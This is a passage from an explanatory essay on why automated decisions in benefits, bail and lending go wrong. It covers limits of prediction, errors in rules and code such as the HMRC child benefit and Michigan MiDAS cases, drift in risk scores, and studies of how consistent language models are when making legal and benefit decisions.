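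A model trained on fewer than 1,000 survey cases scored 0.76. The score was higher partly because births were more common in the survey sample, but it was still 0.63 after the researchers adjusted for this. A model using only people's answers about whether they intended to have children scored 0.64, and most of the submitted survey models did not beat it.

The researchers then simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Under their assumptions, this luck would limit even a fully informed register model to between 0.88 and 0.96. The actual models scored well below that. Much of their error therefore came from missing facts, imperfect methods or luck in other parts of life. McLanahan's two explanations could both be right.

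*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports a more hopeful result. Language models could extract useful predictions from essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958. The sample may not resemble today's pupils, and a benefit agency would rarely have an essay to read. Still, the result suggests that a new kind of evidence can help where many more records of the existing kind would not.

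These results don't show what the newest models can do. The Dutch contest took place in 2024, so its language model is well behind those of 2026. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and left out newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance to make predictions from many kinds of table. Better models might well reduce learning error, but they still could not have predicted that Bella's father would die.

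### COMPAS against untrained people

Courts face a similar problem when they predict reoffending. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared the risk assessment tool COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and past offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula with two variables did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 by Dressel and Farid's count.

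Both figures look less impressive compared with the base rate. About 48 per cent of defendants in the data were rearrested, so someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw a few highly predictive facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. A judge has to sort through reports and statements, and may never find out what happened to the defendant. Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with 645 participants, varying the feedback, the base rate and the amount of information. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the COMPAS data, with the last row calculated from the base rates.

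| Who or what made the prediction | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People told the result each time | 64 | 83 |
| People not told the result | 62 | 60 |
| COMPAS | 65 | 89 |
| Lin and colleagues' own model | 68 | 89 |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52 | 89 |

The first column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people did much worse than COMPAS, mainly because they overestimated the risk of a rare event even though the researchers had told them how rare it was. But COMPAS did only as well as a rule that predicts nobody will be rearrested, and that rule is useless to a judge who has to decide between defendants.

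A fairer comparison is how well people and tools rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues gave participants ten extra facts about defendants, such as their work and drug use, from a dataset in which 9 per cent of people returned to prison. The half of defendants whom participants ranked riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, compared with 50 per cent for a half chosen at random. The riskiest half included 74 per cent when ranked by the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, an established scoring tool, and 80 per cent when ranked by the researchers' own model.

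The extra facts improved the model's rankings but hardly helped people. More information therefore helps only if the decision-maker can use it, and software seems better at using it than untrained people. The experiments don't show how well experienced judges would do.

### Thin credit files and noisy scores

In lending, a shortage of records affects some groups more than others. A thin file is a credit report with few loans or only a few years of history. Nadia's would be an extreme case because she had never borrowed.

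Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, matched the credit records of 50 million anonymised American consumers with data on mortgages and personal characteristics. They tested a widely used credit score with a measure called AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. For minority and low-income mortgage applicants, the AUC was 7 to 9 per cent lower than for other applicants.

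A noisy score can hurt a good borrower even if it isn't biased against her. Suppose applicants from her group have an average default risk of 10 per cent, the lender approves anyone below 6 per cent, and her score implies 4 per cent. A lender that trusts the score might give it 80 per cent of the weight and the group average the rest. Its estimate of her risk is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 per cent, so she gets the loan. If the score is noisy enough to justify only half the weight, the estimate rises to 7 per cent and the lender refuses her.

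Blattner and Nelson found that better modelling barely narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups, even when they trained a separate model for each group using machine learning and hundreds of variables. Differences in people's credit files, such as their length, past defaults and range of accounts, explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no recorded default, and may partly reflect real differences between the groups in how predictable their repayments are.

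They then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for every group, and gaps in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been wrong to reject, given what the lenders could have known. Thin files and other differences in the records account for only part of the imprecision, so improving the records alone might close less than half of the approval gap.

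Blattner and Nelson's simulation left the groups' underlying default risks unchanged, and they had to estimate risk for people who never got a mortgage. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision, in this case approval. They worked around it partly by looking at how rejected applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans.

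Refusals can also prolong the lack of information. An applicant who cannot get a loan cannot build up a record of repaying one, so her file may be just as thin the next time she applies.

### Finding poor households through their phones

Governments in poorer countries often have no reliable record of household income. Togo faced this problem when it made emergency cash payments during the pandemic. Its Novissi programme used satellite images to find poorer areas and mobile phone records to estimate which subscribers were poor.

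According to Devpolicy, this approach identified 47 per cent of poor people in the rural programme, while choosing recipients by area alone would have identified 33 per cent. The programme also required a phone and a valid SIM card, and 15 per cent of people lived in households without a phone. A more accurate model would not have helped them, because they had no phone records to analyse.

Phone data did less well in Bangladesh. A phone-based model identified 32 per cent of the poorest households, according to Devpolicy's summary of a 2025 working paper by Emily Aiken and four co-authors. A proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from facts such as its housing, education and possessions, identified 52 per cent. Both methods used machine learning, so the difference came from the information. But phone data cost less to collect and could still be the better choice for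 screening a very large population.

Adding survey answers to phone data may help. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in Afghanistan that reached an AUC of 0.78 this way. But a survey takes time and money, and Togo was trying to pay people in an emergency.

### Whether a weak prediction is good enough

Togo's results are the best argument against this pessimism. The government had to choose recipients somehow, and a model that misses 53 per cent of poor people is better than a method that misses 67 per cent.

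The same argument applies to bail. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and co-authors that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model could reduce pretrial detention by 40 per cent without increasing crime. If that is right, rejecting the model for its mistakes would leave many people in jail because judges make more mistakes. But the estimate depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

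The strength of the reply depends on what the model is compared with. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model. This might be a judge's discretion or a set of written priorities, and sometimes a formula with two variables would be enough. In Bangladesh, phone data would probably have compared well with random selection, but they performed worse than a household survey.

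Sometimes the alternative to a risk score is a process that was never meant to predict anything. Liu and colleagues describe research on housing vouchers in which the existing priorities reflected several values, including health needs and ties to the local community. An agency that replaced these priorities with a risk score might predict its chosen outcome more accurately but give up aims that people cared about.

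Better predictions may also fail to produce better results. Liu and colleagues cite a study suggesting that a Wisconsin system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out had little or no effect on their success. Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone judging such a system should presume it illegitimate until its developers justify it. That seems reasonable where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or income. It is harder to defend in an emergency like Togo's, where waiting for proof would also have left people without money.

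How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what the decision does to people. The model that divides 100 defendants into 50 with a 10 per cent risk of reoffending and 50 with a 50 per cent risk has an R² of 0.19, equal to the best score for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. If a court uses it to offer housing support to the riskier group, half of the support goes to people who would not have reoffended, and they may welcome it. If the court jails that group instead, it locks up 25 people who would not have reoffended, even though the model does better than picking 50 defendants at random, which would jail about 35 such people.

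## Errors in rules, records and calculations

A benefit agency can often check the facts it needs, such as whether someone has a job, while a court has to predict what a defendant will do. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for thousands of parents because it suspected that they had moved abroad. HMRC's own payroll tax records showed that many of them were working in the UK, so it already had the information it needed to avoid these errors.

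### Flight bookings and child benefit

HMRC pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to get it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep collecting it for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes HMRC's attempt to find these parents by matching claimants against Home Office travel data.

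The UK does not collect border control data when people leave. The Home Office relies mainly on passenger details that airlines send before a flight, which include people who cancel or miss it. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports the case of a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC used only flight data, so families seemed never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and came back across the Irish land border.

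HMRC knew about some of these weaknesses. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked the payroll records and left a parent alone if there was evidence of a continuing job in the UK. Those staff were not available for the full rollout in August 2025, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The travel data now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences that had ended before their child was born.

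HMRC stopped the payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then wrote to ask for proof of residence. Parents who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Around mid-October, HMRC realised that something was wrong, but it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. By the time it stopped, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

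HMRC told the auditors that staff carried out each suspension, so it did not use automated decision-making. That may be true, but the staff acted on a computer match without the evidence that would have contradicted the match.

HMRC took months to count the mistakes correctly. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants, or 72 per cent. HMRC then found that its figures wrongly included cases it had never opened, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In September Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave Parliament a lower count of about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 ineligible ones, with around 100 cases still open. On these figures, about 61 per cent of the completed enquiries involved people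 entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, the figure was 744 out of 826, or 90 per cent.

Even the later count is uncertain. HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who really had left. It also ended payments to parents who didn't reply, some of whom may have been entitled to the money.

HMRC later brought back a simple version of the payroll check, which cleared 5,327 people, or 38 per cent of everyone HMRC had cleared or found eligible by April 2026. These are the clearest errors, because there were payroll records that could be used to clear these people. A self-employed parent whose trip fell through had no payroll record, so that case is closer to a lack of information.

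HMRC apologised, backdated the payments and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million by finding parents who were not entitled to payments.

Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records and given parents at least a month to reply before stopping any payments. In the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process, almost half of the parents were ineligible. The flags are therefore still wrong about half the time, but most people wrongly flagged should now get a letter and keep their benefit.

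### MiDAS and the presumption of fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide that claimants had committed fraud, often with no human involvement.

MiDAS used logic trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. According to Justia's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants received a fraud finding if they failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. Fraud requires intent, and a person may fail to return a form because they have moved house. An unreturned form or an odd answer is a reasonable ground for asking another question.

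Some of the discrepancies were not real. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that averaged quarterly wages had played a part in 72 per cent of one batch of reversed findings.

A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of 400 per cent. If *B* is the amount of benefit, the bill was

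*B* + 4*B* = 5*B*,

before interest. Someone who had received $10,000 therefore owed $50,000. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, writes as a law professor who represented some of these claimants. She reports that the agency sent decisions to out-of-date addresses, in some cases about claims from as far back as 2007. People who did not appeal within 30 days lost the chance to have their case heard, whether or not they had received the letter, and the state could then take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Raji and colleagues mention one man, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy. The state cleared him two years later.

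The penalties went to the state. Kohl, citing an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, writes that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started.

In 2016 the state reviewed some of the system's fraud findings, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of those it reviewed were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. The system had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 it reviewed.

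People, including Kohl, often quote the 93 per cent as the error rate for the whole system. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports lower figures from a fuller review, which covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
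| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent, were reversed. Investigators seem to have reduced errors, although the software may have sent them a different kind of case. Nearly half of the findings they were involved in were still reversed.

The agency said that most of the people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to defraud anyone. If so, a typical claimant with a $50,000 bill might have owed the $10,000 but should never have faced the $40,000 penalty. The agency was describing its own mistakes, so its account may understate them.

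Under the working test, this was mainly a capability failure. A system designed to punish fraud and able to identify who had committed it would have spared most of these people. Kohl quotes the company that built MiDAS as saying the software did what the state wanted, which leaves open whether catching fraud was the only aim.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also cut the penalty to 100 per cent. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement, to which a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' lawyers say in Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people share it. Many others got nothing, because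 eligibility depended partly on when the state first took their money, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. Kohl adds that the state was still collecting from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

### Mistakes in turning a policy into code

Before a computer applies a benefit rule, ministers or legislators settle the policy, lawyers draft it, officials work out the details, and programmers write the code. If one of them makes a mistake, everyone after them may do their own job correctly and still produce the wrong result.

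Suppose a state offers eight hours of home care a day to anyone who cannot get out of bed *or* use the toilet without help, but the programmer writes "and" instead of "or". A woman who needs help getting out of bed, but can then use the toilet alone, has her care cut to four hours. The nurse assessed her correctly and the computer recorded the assessment correctly, so checking her records would not reveal the error. Someone would have to compare the code with the rule to find it.

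An algorithm in Arkansas cut disabled residents' home care until a court struck it down, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian.

In New Zealand, the mistake was in the law. A 2025 Act requires the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once every 52 weeks that people on certain payments still qualify. Parliament should have exempted the Winter Energy Payment, but the officials preparing the legislation assumed the checks wouldn't affect pensioners' winter payments and left out the exemption. After the Act came into force in March 2026, the ministry wrongly suspended winter payments to 16,720 pensioners and veterans. The most anyone lost was NZ$468.21.

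A staff member raised the problem on 30 April. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*, staff and clients kept asking about it for three months and were told the system was working as the legislation intended. The ministry's own review called this answer "technically correct". Senior managers did not hear about the problem until 13 August.

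The system applied the Act as written, so this counts as an error only if the system was meant to carry out the policy behind the Act. In that case, somebody made the error when writing the policy into the Act. This reading seems better, since ministers apologised for the result and the review recommended changing the law.

### Were staff or software to blame in New Zealand?

The same annual checks also stopped payments to people who had sent in their details on time. The ministry said staff had not processed all the details before the payments expired (*People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error*, Otago Daily Times). This affected 2,460 people's main benefits and 11,990 people's supplementary payments, such as help with rent or the costs of disability. People who lost a main benefit missed out on NZ$390 on average, and the worst affected missed out on nearly NZ$3,000.

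The government had expected to automate much of the work. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that the notes to the bill proposed automated decision-making for parts of the reviews, to free up frontline staff. But only about 46 per cent of the reviews were submitted digitally and around 80 per cent needed a member of staff, according to Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days*. Automatic emails warning people that their payments would stop led more of them to contact an office that was already behind.

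The forms in the backlog were waiting for a person to process them, and there is little sign that software judged any of the claims wrongly. The expiry dates suggest that payments stopped unless somebody acted in time. If so, automation helped turn a staff shortage into lost income, though it didn't cause the shortage.

The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) blames hurried lawmaking and the loss of hundreds of jobs. As a trade union, the association has an interest in saying so, but the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives a similar account, blaming a gap in the legislation and an underestimate of the work. People therefore caused most of the failure, in drafting the law and planning the checks. The ministry repaid everyone it had identified but paid no compensation,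 because the law does not authorise it.

### A wrong score from a correct file

Software sometimes miscalculates even when the records and the rule are correct. In credit scoring, such an error can affect many companies' decisions because one company calculates the score and many others use it.

Tom, a hypothetical borrower, opened his first account 15 years ago. His credit agency adds two points for each year since then, which gives him 30 of his 690 points. His lender approves anyone with at least 680. The agency then updates its software, and the new version misreads dates from Tom's bank and treats his oldest account as new. His score falls to 660, and the lender refuses him.

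This error is hard for Tom to discover. His credit file shows the right date, so requesting a copy would give him nothing to dispute. The lender's software also worked properly, since 660 is less than 680. Nadia, by contrast, could at least have seen the stranger's debt on her file and recognised that it wasn't hers.

A calculation fault can also raise credit scores. If the software overlooked missed payments, some people would get loans they could not afford. They would be unlikely to complain, so the agency might hear only about mistakes that lowered scores.

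Correcting the software fixes Tom's next credit score but doesn't reverse the lender's decision to refuse him a loan. The same lender would still approve someone whose score fell from 800 to 770, so a 30-point error harms some people a great deal and others not at all. To undo the harm, the credit agency would have to tell each lender which scores were wrong, and each lender would have to redo those decisions with the correct scores.

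### Why one mistake becomes thousands

Human officials misread rules too, but usually not all in the same way. Suppose 100 clerks each decide 400 cases, and each clerk has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding a rule. On average, five clerks get it wrong and mishandle 2,000 of the 40,000 cases. If one program decides all the cases instead, and its programmer has the same 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding the rule, the average is still 2,000, but the program will either apply the rule correctly to all 40,000 cases or misapply it to every one.

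Automation can therefore produce a disaster even when it is at least as accurate as people on average. It also removes the warning sign of inconsistent answers. When clerks disagree, two people in the same position get different answers, and one may ask why. Software gives both people the same answer, which can easily be mistaken for proof that the answer is right. This may be partly why the New Zealand staff who asked about winter payments made no progress.

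On the other hand, a mistake that affects a large share of cases is easy to find if someone checks a few of them properly. In Michigan, where 85 per cent of the reviewed findings by software alone were wrong, the chance that three random cases would include at least one wrong finding is

1 − 0.15³ = 0.997.

An official who carefully examined the facts of three cases afresh would almost certainly have found a problem, but one who only confirmed that a form was missing would have agreed with the software.

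Mistakes with a common cause can also be quick to reverse. New Zealand's minister learned of the winter payment problem on a Thursday, and the ministry had resolved it by Saturday morning, according to her account in the Otago Daily Times article *Louise Upston refuses to apologise after benefits wrongly suspended*. For the backlog, however, the ministry could not at first give a number, because the information was in individual client files. HMRC could likewise make its 5,327 reinstatements automatically because one check against payroll records identified everyone in the group.

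MiDAS's errors were harder to correct, even though the fault was in its rules, because the right finding was not the same for all of the many people it had treated as fraudsters. Reviewers had to decide whether each person had intended to defraud the state, and they finished two years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

The agency could have cancelled every finding that the software made alone and reopened only the suspicious ones. Going by the later review, doing this in 2015 would have cancelled about 34,000 wrong findings, along with about 6,000 that reviewers later upheld. At that point, the state might still have been able to stop collecting some of the money.

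## Systems that become unreliable or inconsistent

MiDAS had faulty rules from the start. Other systems work well at first but become misleading later without any change to the software, and some give different answers to the same case within hours. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) counts both as problems of reliability.

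### When a score stops meaning what it used to

Suppose a court's risk tool gives 100 defendants a score of 30 per cent because, in the data used to build the tool, police rearrested 30 of every 100 similar people within two years. The state then decriminalises cannabis possession, which had accounted for half of those arrests. Police now rearrest only 15 of the 100 defendants, but the tool still scores each of them at 30 per cent. If the court supervises anyone with a score of 20 per cent or more, it will keep supervising these defendants even though their risk is now 15 per cent.

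In this example only the law changed, but a change in the population can have the same effect. If a city opens a good treatment programme, for instance, people with a given record of drug offences may become less likely to reoffend.

The obvious correction is to halve every score, a simple form of recalibration, which means rescaling scores to match how often the outcome now occurs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that standard recalibration methods keep people in the same order of risk, so they don't make a tool better at distinguishing people who will reoffend from those who won't.

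Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants faced drug charges and the other 50 faced burglary charges. Before the reform, police would have rearrested 15 from each group. Afterwards they rearrest 3 of the drug defendants and 12 of the burglary defendants. Halving the scores gives everyone 15 per cent, which is right on average but too high for the drug defendants, whose actual risk is 6 per cent, and too low for the burglary defendants, whose actual risk is 24 per cent. Someone would have to refit the model on cases from after the reform to distinguish the two groups.

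A tool that predicts arrest within two years, as the COMPAS general recidivism scale does, cannot be fully checked without two years of follow-up. Early arrests might give some warning, but the full effect of a reform in January 2026 would not be clear until 2028.

New Jersey's bail reform shows how hard it is to tell whether a tool still works. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of New York's Bail Reform* (2021) reports that in 2017 the state made a pretrial risk tool mandatory and also restricted both bail and detention to high-risk defendants. Liu and colleagues note that a tool's effect is difficult to isolate when it is introduced alongside a wider reform. Descriptive figures suggest that pretrial rearrest rates did not rise afterwards. That is encouraging about the reform, but it doesn't show whether each score still corresponded to the same level of risk, since risk could have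 fallen for some defendants and risen for others. The reform probably also changed whom judges released. A tool built on older records would have been based partly on data about people who were free only because they could afford bail.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out old data. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, had bail records from Harris County, Texas, going back to 2009, but used only those from 2020 onwards, when magistrates were consistently applying the rules of a 2019 legal settlement. A court that buys a ready-made tool can't easily exclude old data from it.

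Credit models can also become unreliable in a recession. Suppose a model fitted in good years gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4 per cent risk of default. The lender expects 40 defaults and sets its interest rates accordingly, but unemployment rises and 80 borrowers default. Doubling the risk estimates would help if everyone's risk had doubled, but much less if most of the new defaults came from restaurant workers with clean credit records.

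Refitting a credit model too soon in a recession could make it less accurate. If lenders grant payment holidays, fewer borrowers will officially miss a payment even as their finances deteriorate. A model trained on data from those months would underestimate the risk of lending to struggling borrowers.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity, or model multiplicity, occurs when several equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) distinguishes this from the inconsistency of a single model.

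For example, an analyst trains two credit models on the same past loans, and each is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. Both are wrong about the same 40 people, so each makes another 60 mistakes that the other avoids. They therefore disagree about 120 applicants, or 12 per cent. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of two models that make yes-or-no predictions, and *c* is the share of people both get wrong, then

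disagreement = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*c*.

Here that is 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.12.

The accuracy of two models is a poor guide to how often they disagree. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of defendants in the experiments described earlier. An equally accurate second tool could agree with it every time or, if the two never made the same mistake, disagree with it about 70 per cent of defendants. The real figure would probably be much lower, since most tools rely on similar facts, such as age and past offences, but a court could not find it by comparing only the tools' accuracy.

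Manchanda and colleagues searched for every simple decision tree that predicted a magistrate's bail decisions about as well as the best one did, a collection called a Rashomon set. They found 1,188 such trees for one magistrate and 27 for another. Equally accurate models can use completely different variables. These trees predict what magistrates do, not whether defendants reoffend, but developers of risk tools face the same choice between models.

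The choice may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as how an analyst fills in missing values or which random number starts the training. If Nadia is one of the 120 applicants, that detail determines whether she can replace her van. The chosen model will produce the same decision every time, so rerunning her application won't reveal the problem. To detect it, the lender would have to train several models and compare their decisions.

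A lender could reply that it has to pick one model, and that the other would be no more accurate. That is reasonable if Nadia can go elsewhere. Suppose she applies to five lenders with different models, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing her. The chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If they all use the same model, the chance is 30 per cent. Priest cites research arguing that arbitrariness matters morally in its own right, especially when one system makes decisions on a large scale.

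### Language models that change their answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of small differences in how computers round numbers and divide up work.

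*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) measured inconsistency by putting 500 legal questions to each of several models 20 times, asking which party should win. If a model picks one party 14 times and the other 6 times, its stability on that question is 70 per cent. Different models were mostly unstable on different questions, so the difficulty of the law doesn't explain much of the variation. A legal expert who reviewed contradictory answers found that they gave different weight to the arguments or interests involved.

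The closest experiment to a benefits decision concerns housing aid. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,584 real assessments of homeless households in St. Louis. Two small language models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, chose which household in each pair should get more intensive help. The researchers combined each model's choices into a ranking, then repeated the procedure. The table shows the correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

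| Households | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the front of the queue in one run could easily be near the back in the next. Some of the difference may come from the method, since each ranking used a random selection of about 40 per cent of the possible pairs. The researchers also had to use small models that could run on their own computers, to keep the records confidential. They tried eight other models, including GPT-4, in a simpler test using ten published pairs of households. These models generally gave the same answer when given the same pair again.

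*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on sentencing, using 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The versions changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defence lawyer's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial online. At a temperature of zero, changing a detail altered the outcome in more than 15 per cent of judgments on average. Some of these differences in outcome were probably random, because a model may give a new answer even when the facts stay the same, but most of the models also showed systematic bias.

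Priest tested whether a person's writing style affects the outcome of a complaint about a financial company. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 real complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, backgrounds and levels of education. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives probabilities instead of writing text, then each decided what remedy the complainants should get. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites changed a fact despite instructions to preserve them all, but the inconsistency remained among rewrites in which two independent checks found no important change.

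Those percentages may understate the problem for borderline complaints. If 90 of every 100 complaints would get no money in any style, an overall disagreement rate of 5 per cent means a rate of 50 per cent among the other ten. But all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style, so their decisions were far from random overall.

A loan example in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows why inconsistent decisions can be hard to notice. A model approved a dental hygienist's request for $3,064 when the application was in flawless English, but rejected a version with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors. The reasoning for the rejection cited her credit score, which was the same both times. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

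A larger experiment with newer models found less evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Changing an applicant's name to suggest a different race or gender made no statistically significant difference after correction. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places in rankings of four.

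A lack of group bias doesn't prove that individual decisions are stable. If changing the names on loan applications causes 50 people to lose a loan and 50 others to gain one, the average difference is zero. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how much the answers varied when they repeated a request.

These were all laboratory tests, so they don't show how often a deployed system gives inconsistent answers about real claimants or defendants. A deployed system might be more consistent if everyone had to fill in the same form, or less consistent if it had to read long, disorganised case files.

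### Whether better models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and customer service tasks such as issuing refunds. Each model attempted each task five times. Newer models were much more accurate, but their results still varied considerably between attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't.

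Hägele and colleagues divided error into bias and variance and compared different sizes of one family of models, Qwen3. As the models got larger, inconsistency (variance) made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions its share seemed to grow, though the trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model is more consistent. Suppose a small model has an average squared error of 0.30, of which 0.15 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. The share is 50 per cent for the small model and 80 per cent for the larger one, but the larger model is both more accurate and more consistent.

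Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were fairer in sentencing, and larger ones may have been more inconsistent. But most of the models they tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. Better models may well become dependable at simple jobs such as adding up Nadia's wages. The evidence gives less reason to expect this when a model has to weigh conflicting considerations, as a judge does.

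### Inconsistent judges and caseworkers

People are inconsistent too. Participants in a study of American food benefits expected language models to make caseworkers' interpretations of policy more uniform, according to *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025).

Manchanda and colleagues used 22,361 bail cases to measure how consistently 21 Texas magistrates chose between setting cash bail and releasing defendants on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76 per cent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. They also estimated that two of the magistrates would disagree in 94 per cent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

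The matched cases behind the 55 per cent figure were probably not typical, so magistrates may agree more often in their everyday work. They refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, so two cases picked at random would have the same outcome about 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²).

Some apparent inconsistency also comes from facts missing from the data. Between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any of the good models of that magistrate's behaviour. The researchers read a sample of the files and traced every such decision in it to a recording error, charges outside the county, or case details that the database didn't include. A magistrate may therefore have a good reason to treat two defendants differently even when they look similar in the data.

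Differences between judges are harder to justify when chance determines who hears the case. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes 1,003 drug defendants in Washington, D.C., who were randomly assigned to judges who tended to give longer or shorter sentences. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model given only the judges' surnames could usefully predict the outcome. The paper treats these differences as a stable feature of individual judges' behaviour, and not necessarily as a flaw to correct.

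The evidence about caseworkers is less direct. In St. Louis, the official vulnerability score was only slightly better than chance at predicting which families and young people received intensive housing help. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that caseworkers use their own judgement, but the availability of housing also affects who gets it. The result doesn't show whether two caseworkers would treat the same family differently.

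It is hard to say whether people or language models are more consistent, because the Texas study compared similar cases, while the experiments with language models mostly repeated or reworded the same case. Researchers can't test magistrates by repeating a case, because they would remember it.

### Why consistency can repeat a mistake

Rabanser and colleagues measure a model's consistency on a task as

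(2*p* − 1)²,

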